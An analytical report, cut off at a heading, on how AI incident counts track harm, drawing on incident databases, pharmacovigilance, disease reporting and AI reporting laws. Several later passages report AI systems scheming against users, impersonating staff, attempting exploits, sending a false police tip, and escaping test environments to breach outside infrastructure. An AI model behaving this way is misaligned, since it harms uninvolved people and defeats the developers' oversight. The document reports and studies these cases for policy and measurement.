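When a harm is new, almost every case gets its own record. Once there are thousands of cases, editors need rules to keep the archive readable, and these rules make the number of records a less reliable measure of how many people were harmed. The guide by Atherton and McGregor, updated in October 2026, has four relevant rules.

The first rule concerns *variants*, new events that match a known incident in system, causes and harm. If nobody knows which system was involved, the guide recommends a looser "related incident" link, which leaves both events with their own records. Repeated failures of a well-known product can therefore count as one incident with variants, while two scams made with unidentified tools count as two. More than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 have an unknown developer, as Booth noted, so a rising share of scams in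 the database could partly reflect this rule.

The editors seem to use variants sparingly. The batch for May to July 2026 gives separate incident numbers to at least six incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis and at least nine involving suspected AI fabrications in court papers. This is some evidence that the variant rule isn't yet hiding familiar harms. Still, nine court cases in three months is a small sample of a problem that has produced more than 2,000 decisions.

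The second rule lets editors treat a coordinated campaign as one incident. They can add a separate record for a victim or event within it if that has its own documentation and would be useful to find, but the guide tells them not to create extra records "merely to multiply records for every post, image, transaction, or target." Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. Incident 1566 covers a man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a scam that used a voice imitating a relative. Each counts as one incident. If scammers go from working alone to working in large rings, the number of victims can multiply while the number of records falls.

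Counting people instead of records helps only partly. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many cases of harm each record contained. The study found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Nearly all of the increase in cases came from two records, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Records rose sixfold and cases at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure is a believable estimate of how much harm grew.

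The third rule classifies a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events as an *issue*, the database's term for a risk or concern, rather than an incident. This keeps out vague claims and avoids counting the same victims twice, but it also excludes the evidence that becomes most common as a harm grows, such as police statistics, industry surveys and company totals. The OECD's monitor does count such reports, but each adds only one record, as Onfido's did.

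The last rule separates harm from "ordinary friction." A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can count as harm, but a chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't if nobody relies on it. Thousands of complaints about an outage don't make it an incident either, unless it has serious consequences such as interrupting emergency care. The distinction partly reflects real differences in harm. If lawyers get better at catching invented citations before filing, the database will have fewer incidents because courts and clients have suffered less.

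Whether other cases count as incidents depends on what people are used to. Atherton lists one that the database numbered as an incident in early 2026, in which Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot reportedly insulted a user who had asked for help with code. That was unusual enough to make news. If chatbots insulted people every day, an editor might well classify the same behavior as friction rather than an incident.

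This invented example shows the combined effect. In year 1 there are 10 voice-cloning scams, each with its own news story and record. In year 5 there are 1,000 scams.

| Scams in year 5 | Cases | New incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Run by one ring | 600 | 1 |
| Known only from a police total | 300 | 0 |
| Same tool and method as a known incident | 90 | 0 |
| Documented separately | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11 |

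Harm has grown a hundredfold, but the incident count has risen only from 10 to 11, even though every editor followed the rules and no journalist lost interest.

### A test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the AI Incident Database against a record that doesn't depend on the press. Abraham and colleagues examined its 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and compared those from 2019 on with the collisions that companies had to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The results are unflattering, and they come partly from one of the database's own people, Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the editors' guide.

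In the first comparison, the two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect proportion and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting produced the best match, but raised the correlation only to 0.199.

For the second comparison, the team sorted each month in each series into one of six phases, running from no known cases to a harm that is rare and under control. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that was actually achieved:

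kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

The team used an algorithm to find the months when each series shifted to a new level. It found five shifts in California's data and three in the database's, but only two matched, in February 2021 and November 2024. The database showed no shift in April 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing, or in August 2023, which the team links to the suspension of Cruise, then one of the main robotaxi companies.

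The Cruise case suggests that the two sources can diverge when news about a technology peaks just as people stop using it. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet, and the company soon paused its operations. Its reported collisions fell to almost nothing. In the database, the average number of incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the pause than in the six months before, which the team attributes to a burst of press coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but the explanation is plausible.

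Abraham and colleagues conclude that the database's monthly series carries "essentially no information" about which phase California's collisions were in. But several features of their test would have produced poor results even if the database had recorded a steady share of collisions.

California's list includes only collisions in the state, while the database's 75 incidents include events in other states and some that weren't collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

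The database's counts are also tiny, with no incidents in most months, which would weaken the correlation even if the reporting rate never changed. As a hypothetical example, suppose California's collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each has an 8% chance of reaching the database. The expected correlation is then only about 0.42. If half of the database's incidents could never appear on California's list, the expected correlation drops to about 0.22. With around 74 months of data, a result of 0.123 would be unsurprising.

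Months without incidents also lowered agreement in the phase comparison. The database had 46 such months, which all fell into the first phase, "no evidenced occurrence." California had no months in that phase, so agreement could not have exceeded 46%, however well the database followed the larger swings.

The change points are little help in judging whether the two series agree. They are all multiples of five months apart, which suggests that the algorithm considered only every fifth month, leaving about 14 possible dates. Three dates picked at random from 14 would match at least two of California's five about 27% of the time, so the two matches aren't evidence of agreement. The three misses aren't strong evidence of disagreement either, because the algorithm had little data for finding a shift in the database's series.

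The paper gives the period of overlap as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but reports results for 85 months without explaining the other 11. If one series had no data for those 11 months, including them would have weakened the agreement. The paper also gives the range of monthly collisions in California as 0 to 22, but states that every month had at least one.

The test shows that the database's monthly counts are no substitute for California's collision counts. It can't show whether the database recorded a smaller share of collisions as robotaxis became familiar. Finding out would require checking which collisions on California's list the database recorded, then comparing that share from year to year for crashes of similar severity.

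### The editors' case for keeping records

Atherton and McGregor, who run the AI Incident Database, describe it as strongest "as a map of documented events" and of how institutions respond to them. They warn researchers not to use its counts to compare the safety of different systems without a good measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses.

One argument for incident databases is that they preserve reports that would otherwise disappear. Editors save the full text of each source, so a record can outlast the original web page. Atherton's work on Kosovo made a trend line unusable, but it also collected cases that had received little or no attention outside the country. A researcher studying how fake videos affect small democracies would gladly give up the trend line for those cases.

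Incident records also help people prevent repeats, which is the AI Incident Database's stated purpose. In August 2026, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argued on its blog that incident data become more valuable when organizations use them this way. This use depends little on incident counts, as Incident 1828 shows. Epoch AI, a research organization, says that AI agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs interacted with its staff and website on three occasions in late October 2026. The database lists all three events under one number, with a title that mentions attempted exploits and impersonation of staff. Anyone who runs similar tests can learn from that record, however common such events are elsewhere.

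Abraham and colleagues make a similar point about robotaxis. By reading the incidents instead of counting them, they identified three that marked turning points in California: Waymo's first, in February 2016, one in June 2022 that showed Cruise had arrived, and the one in October 2023 that led to Cruise's exit. They see this as evidence that a panel of experts could judge the state of a harm from the database even without official data. The idea is reasonable, but the team already knew the outcome. A fairer test would give the records to people who hadn't seen California's figures and ask them to judge events as they happened.

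The last argument is that a database sets a minimum for the number of incidents. If it holds 40 genuine cases, at least 40 happened. Mengesha and colleagues therefore do not let an estimate of harm fall below the recorded number. The database lists allegations without a judgment on whether they are true, and the OECD's monitor has many duplicates, so either count could in principle exceed the true figure. Mengesha and colleagues think underreporting is severe enough that this seldom matters.

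Counts from public reports give a minimum for the number of people harmed, and that minimum can be extremely low. After cleaning, the monitor's records on chatbots and self-harm included four people harmed in 2025, compared with an estimated 4 million conversations that went wrong. Much of that gap comes from definitions, since most bad conversations don't lead to a death or an injury that a newspaper could report. Minimums also can't show whether harm is rising or falling. The recorded number rose from one person in 2024 to four in 2025, but the actual number could have quadrupled or fallen from 1,000 to 500.

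## Reports from users, victims and bystanders

Some people who see AI cause harm report it themselves. A woman who loses money to a cloned voice can tell the police or her bank, and a programmer whose AI assistant deletes a folder can complain to the company or post a screenshot. These complaints don't depend on an editor finding the story interesting, so they might remain a more reliable signal than news coverage once a harm is familiar. But they do depend on people deciding to report. Most of the evidence on that decision comes from medicine and consumer fraud, where researchers have studied it for decades.

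### Before anyone complains

People report an AI harm only if they notice it, blame AI for it, know where to report it and think reporting is worth the trouble.

Some harms are hard for the victim to notice. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm sees only a rejection email. Someone whose delusion a chatbot encourages may feel understood, so a relative may notice the harm first. Familiarity helps people spot some harms sooner, such as scams they have heard of, but users who correct a chatbot's mistakes every day may stop thinking of them as harms.

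As AI harms become familiar, people are quicker to blame AI, sometimes wrongly. Once voice cloning is widely known, some victims of a human impersonator will report a cloned voice, which adds false cases to the count. More people also learn where to complain as agencies open and advertise reporting channels.

Familiarity is most likely to weaken people's sense that a report is worthwhile. A user who tells everyone about the first bizarre thing an AI agent does might not mention the fiftieth. Shame can also keep people quiet. *Estimating the prevalence of infectious diseases from under-reported age-dependent compulsorily notification databases* lists stigma among the reasons that sick people avoid doctors, and victims of romance scams or fake nude images may stay silent for the same reason. But people who hope for a refund have a reason to report fraud however common it is.

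### What fraud victims do

Surveys can measure what share of victims complain, because they also reach victims who never did. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used three surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission, in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims complained to someone other than family and friends. They mostly went to whoever might return their money: 30% of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Fewer than 3% told any government body, and fewer than 1% told a state or federal one.

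The share of victims who complained hardly changed between surveys. Many kinds of fraud were already old in 2005, so this is good evidence that people can keep complaining about a routine harm at a steady rate. The evidence is weaker for complaints to the government, which are too rare for a survey to measure precisely. Among 1,000 victims, a 3% rate means about 30 complaints, and chance alone could move the measured rate by a third in either direction.

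Complaint rates varied much more by type of fraud than by year. Around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to the government or the Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles complaints about companies, compared with fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. If scammers moved from debt relief to weight-loss products, complaints could fall sharply even if the number of victims stayed the same.

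The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published its first figures on AI in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. These complaints made up 2.2% of the 1,008,597 the center received. That total was 17% higher than the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This may be because AI helps scammers steal more, or because people who lose a lot look harder into how it happened.

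The FBI's AI figure counts complaints that refer to AI, as PPC Land explains, so it depends on what victims recognize and choose to mention. The FBI said the true figure could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau tied $632 million of the $8.6 billion that people lost to investment scams to AI.

A first figure for AI scams can't show a trend, and later figures could rise just because more victims recognize AI. Eventually the bias could reverse. Once most scams involve AI, victims may not think to mention it, just as few people who lose money to a fraudulent email would bother to say that the thief used a computer.

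### The Weber effect

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports about products in everyday use for much longer than anyone has for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of suspected side effects reported by patients, health professionals and drug companies. As with AI, somebody usually has to notice a problem, attribute it to the product and decide to report it.

In 1984 J.C.P. Weber described how British reports of side effects from seven anti-inflammatory painkillers rose for about two years after approval and then declined. Researchers call this pattern the *Weber effect*, and textbooks still warn about it. It seems to arise because doctors report what surprises them about a new drug and lose interest as it becomes familiar. British rules may also have contributed, because the Black Triangle program told doctors to watch for side effects especially closely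 during a drug's first two years.

Weber wrote that only reports of mild or trivial reactions declined, while doctors continued to report serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, at a fairly constant rate. His claim was also narrower than the usual summary of it.

Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, looked for the pattern in 334,984 FDA reports on 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. Reports typically rose for the first three quarters after approval and then stayed fairly level for the next 13. The team had enough data on 42 of the drugs to fit a trend line from the end of the second year to the end of the fourth. Reports fell significantly for six of these, rose significantly for 14 and showed no clear trend for the other 22.

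This is strong evidence against a general rule that reports drop off after two years, but it doesn't show that the reporting rate was steady. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on how many people took each drug. If use doubled while reports stayed level, reports per patient halved. The study also included only drugs with at least 1,000 reports, which could leave out drugs whose reports faded early. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, which paid for the study. The company had built a platform for analyzing FDA reports, so it had an interest in showing that the data were sound.

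Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, examined 50,630 reports on 15 drugs used in cancer care, following each drug for five years. They found five reporting patterns, none of which matched the Weber effect exactly. Reports on ixabepilone came closest, peaking in the second year, falling for two years and then rising slightly.

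For seven of the drugs, Arora and colleagues also estimated use by dividing sales revenue by price. All seven drew more reports in their second year than in their first, but for five of them, growing use hid a fall in reports per unit sold. Reports per unit fell throughout the five years for pemetrexed, but for panitumumab they fell once and then rose for three years. Doctors may have become less inclined to report side effects, or better at preventing them. Revenue divided by price is only a rough measure of use.

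Other studies give mixed results. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the Weber effect for one of the three spinal muscular atrophy drugs it covers in the European Union. Researchers also disagree about what the older studies found. Hoffman and colleagues cite an FDA study of blood-pressure drugs as evidence against the effect after adjusting for use, while Arora and colleagues say it found something close to the effect.

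Reports on an old drug can also recover after a long decline. *Global pharmacovigilance overview of adverse drug reactions associated with propofol* shows that worldwide reports on propofol, a common anesthetic, fell from 2,028 in 1990–94 to 1,188 in 2000–04, then rose to 17,328 in 2020–24. Someone who saw only the decline might have concluded that doctors had grown used to the drug's side effects. The study attributes the later growth to wider use, better reporting systems and greater awareness.

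Most of the reports in the FDA's drug database come from manufacturers, which must submit them by law. This requirement may help keep the counts steady, but voluntary AI complaints lack that support. Weber's distinction between mild and serious reactions is probably more useful for AI. It suggests that people will stop reporting minor chatbot failures well before they stop reporting large financial losses or injuries.

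### Alerts, television and lawsuits

Reports can also surge when a product hasn't changed. *Stimulated reporting* is a rise in reports that follows publicity, such as an official warning, a news story or a lawsuit.

In 2017 New Zealand's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked side-effect reports before and after the media covered the switch. The national reporting center received an average of six reports a month before any coverage and about 25 around the time of three newspaper and online articles. Four television news items then raised the average to 79. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24. Reports returned to about their old level after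 the coverage ended.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the *nocebo effect*, in which people experience side effects because they expect them. Some patients may have had problems all along and learned from television that they could report them. The news also drew on earlier reports, and one bulletin said that more than 200 people had already complained.

Most official warnings have much less effect. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) studied FDA alerts on 100 drugs. For 43 of them, it also used a sham alert date, five quarters before the real one, to see how much reports changed without an alert. In the short term, reports rose by at least half for seven drugs after the real alerts and for seven after the sham ones. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* (Ravindra Reddy, Viswam and colleagues, 2019) found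 no significant overall change in reports across 31 drugs. Reports rose for 11 and fell or held steady for the other 20.

The sham dates are an imperfect control. Regulators often issue an alert because reports of a problem have been increasing, and the year after a sham date includes that increase. For the specific side effects named in the alerts, the median change over a year was a 59% rise after the sham dates and a 5% fall after the real alerts. The real alerts probably came when reports were already high, and doctors may have prescribed the drugs less afterward, so this difference doesn't show that warnings discourage reports.

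Some warnings have large effects. French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after a warning in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. Gentler prompts work more slowly or wear off. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) found that reports rose gradually, with no immediate jump, for 11 drugs that European regulators had marked for extra monitoring. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a campaign at a children's hospital that sharply increased reports, but a year later they were back to their old level.

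Attention to one product may also draw reports away from another. German reports on ADHD drugs fell between 2021 and 2022, and *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* suggests that people may have been reporting side effects of COVID vaccines instead. Complaints about an old AI product could similarly fall when a new one is released.

Lawsuits can generate so many reports that they hide other problems in a database. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes an analysis in which two FDA officials linked 65% of the 27,918 reports on metoclopramide, a stomach drug, to litigation. Analysts look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports, and litigation reports about one side effect shrink the share of the others. For example, if a side effect appears in 2% of ordinary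 reports, its share drops to 0.7% once litigation reports about something else make up 65% of the total. Across the database, about 4% of the drug and side-effect pairs that stood out did so only after the officials removed the litigation reports.

Lawyers' reports can also make a problem look much bigger. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* compares the odds that a report on a given drug mentions bone death with the odds for other drugs. For tenofovir disoproxil, an antiviral, the odds were 158 times as high in all reports but only 6 times as high in reports from health professionals. Lawyers filed 84.5% of the drug's bone-death reports. An agency that collects AI complaints could run the same check if it recorded who filed each one and why.

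### How complete disease reports are

Researchers seldom have a full count of side effects to compare with side-effect reports. Reports of infectious diseases are easier to check, because researchers can search hospital and laboratory records for cases that never reached the health department. American doctors must report certain diseases by law, but they fail to report many cases.

*Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 studies from 1970 to 1999 that together covered 21 diseases. The share of cases reported ranged from 9% to 99%, and depended more on the disease than on the place, period or study design. The average was 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis as a group, and 49% for all the other diseases.

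Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues (2011), in *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006*, found much lower figures when they compared diagnosis codes from eight large health systems with the state's records. For 49 of 53 diseases, the state had heard about fewer than half of the cases. These are some of their estimates for 2000–2006:

| Disease | Share of coded cases reported |
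|---|---|
| Salmonellosis | 45% |
| Campylobacteriosis | 40% |
| Meningococcal disease | 21% |
| Whooping cough | 20% |
| Shigellosis | 18% |
| Tuberculosis | 7% |
| Toxic shock syndrome | 3% |
| Lyme disease | 1% |

The tuberculosis figure is low partly because the codes were unreliable. When the researchers checked medical records, only 29% of patients with a tuberculosis code met the official definition of a case. Adjusting for this raises the reported share to about 24%, which is still far below the average Doyle and colleagues found for the group that includes tuberculosis.

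Severity doesn't guarantee that a harm gets reported. Doctors reported only about a fifth of meningococcal disease cases, even though the disease can kill within hours. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues found that doctors reported diseases with a simple laboratory test, such as salmonellosis, more often than those they had to identify from several symptoms, such as toxic shock. People may likewise report a fake citation, which anyone can look up, far more reliably than a chatbot's contribution to someone's depression.

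Disease reports can miss most cases because the infected people never see a doctor. *Lesson 5* of a CDC training course follows 100 people infected with shigella, which causes diarrhea. 76 felt ill, 28 saw a doctor, 9 had a laboratory culture, 7 tested positive and 6 were reported to the local health department. Someone who counted only the positive tests would calculate a reporting rate of 86%, but only 6% of infections were reported. A survey of people who already know that AI harmed them would miss many victims in the same way.

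These disease reports were incomplete, but in North Carolina the reporting rate was steady. In the three health systems with records for every year, the overall share of cases reported stayed at around 10% from 2000 to 2006. It had been lower in 1995–97, before the state began requiring laboratories as well as doctors to report most of these diseases. The rule change raised the reporting rate, but seven more years of familiarity with the diseases had no visible effect on it.

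Automation can help even more than a new rule, because an automatic laboratory feed sends a positive test result whether or not anyone finds the case interesting. *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting* studied seven diseases in a large county and found that doctors had reported 19.1% of the cases known to the health department, while automatic laboratory feeds had reported 74.7%.

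### Screenshots of AI misbehavior

When an AI agent ignores an instruction or misstates what it has done, its user often has no obvious authority to report it to, but can post a screenshot online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used such posts to look for *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its users or developers don't want. They also counted related behavior, such as openly disobeying a user.

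The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock, surprise or fear, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

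To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other, measured with a form of Cohen's kappa, was 0.70. The model's agreement with their combined ratings was 0.77. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter threshold would have removed about three quarters of them. Some screenshots could also be fake, though the model had instructions to mark down implausible ones.

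Incidents grew much faster than discussion of the subject:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The share of screened posts that qualified as incidents nearly tripled, so more discussion of AI misbehavior can't by itself explain the rise in incidents. It would have raised them only about 1.7-fold. AI companies released several widely used agents during those five months, so exposure probably rose quickly. The agents may also have misbehaved more often per task, or users may have become better at capturing convincing evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations.

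The team also thinks many cases probably go unreported, though it can't say how many. X attracts many technology professionals, who can recognize odd behavior by an AI agent, but confidentiality rules stop some of them from posting about what they see at work. Most of the harm the team found was minor or easy to reverse, and the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents.

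People may stop posting once this behavior is ordinary. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that some users post to find out whether what they saw is unusual, and that reason disappears when everyone knows the answer. Posting also rarely gets anyone a refund, unlike a complaint to a bank. Other users share screenshots to warn people, and they may continue as long as the behavior causes trouble.

The search method could make any decline look steeper. A weary user who writes "it did it again" above a screenshot expresses no shock and may use no word related to scheming, so the search would miss the post. Searching for product names alone would avoid this but would leave many more posts to screen. The scoring is less likely to distort the trend, because one model applied the same written standard to the whole period. A later study that used a newer model would need to rescore the old posts before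 comparing the totals.

If Weber's observation about mild reactions also holds for AI, posts about minor misbehavior will decline first, and posts about the most serious incidents will give the steadiest trend. There are currently too few of the latter to track monthly, since only 30 of the 698 incidents scored 7 or higher, about six a month.

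## Reports that companies are legally required to file

Users can stop complaining about a failure once it no longer surprises them, but a company with a legal duty to report it must keep doing so. The law specifies who must report, which events count and how soon each report is due. As a harm becomes familiar, legally required reports could therefore cover a steadier share of cases than news coverage or voluntary complaints. In North Carolina, for example, legally required disease reports captured a steady share of cases for seven years.

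Reporting laws usually set a severity threshold, which determines whether routine harms appear in the reports. Suppose a law covers only losses above $1 million, and an AI product causes one such loss and 1,000 small ones in a year. The company files one report. If the product causes one large loss and 10,000 small ones the next year, the company still complies by filing one report, and the regulator's count stays the same.

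### AI reporting duties in December 2026

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect at the start of 2027.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Their providers must report every *serious incident*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the act's definition, which covers events that directly or indirectly lead to any of these outcomes:

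- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Reports go to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The practical guide for companies *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* gives the deadlines as 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death and two days for the most severe categories. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns.

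That system isn't working yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so companies will probably file few reports under it before those dates.

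Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay," as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

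California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident*. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
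- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

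New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having good reason to believe it has. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

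| | Applies | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | National authority | No required publication |
| EU, Article 55 | Now | Serious incident, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | AI Office | No required publication |
| California, SB 53 | Now | Critical safety incident, frontier models | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
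| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |

Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Outsiders will learn little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and New York does the same, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different bodies, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. A yearly total without company names would also be hard to turn into a harm rate, because nobody could match the incidents to the use of any particular model.

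The deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, so they are less strict than they look. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so even a 72-hour deadline would hardly have shortened it. If companies look less hard for a failure they have seen many times, they will discover and report fewer cases while still meeting every deadline.

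The thresholds in the state laws exclude most routine harm by design. Even if one incident had caused all $893 million of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025, it would have fallen short of the $1 billion threshold. The EU's threshold is much lower, since a single death can be enough. A suicide might qualify if someone established that a chatbot helped cause it. Mengesha and colleagues still think the EU definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

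A threshold based on deaths or dollars has one advantage for tracking trends, which is that the rule itself can't easily shift as people get used to the harm. Fifty deaths is the same number however routine such deaths become.

The fourth trigger in California's law is less stable because it requires a model's deception to show an *increased* catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify a baseline. If developers come to expect their models to evade monitoring occasionally, they could argue that another case doesn't show an increase in risk.

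### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) calls this the most prominent of a series of AI safety incidents that year. It was serious enough for OpenAI to publish a technical report and allow an outside investigation.

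According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials said the hacks didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the triggers that depend on death or injury. The deception trigger doesn't require an injury, but it excludes tests designed to elicit the deception and requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

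In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of how the rules would be enforced. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the European Commission was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response.

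Lawyers can disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify anyone of the breach. Fischer and Presta write that it arguably doesn't meet the definition of a serious incident, because it didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, violate fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this breach was reportable, though future ones may not be.

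The same event therefore adds one report to the European count and none to California's. If OpenAI's lawyers had read the EU definition more narrowly, the event might not have been added to either count. A change in legal advice could change the European trend even if models behaved the same way.

Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold that American states use. Yet *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. California's first yearly summary could therefore list no breakouts, even though state officials knew of dozens that year. If every breakout falls below the threshold, the count will stay at zero no matter how fast breakouts increase.

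The public instead heard about these breakouts from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the AI firms themselves, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). The AI firms' disclosures were often slow. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

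### Whether to lower the threshold

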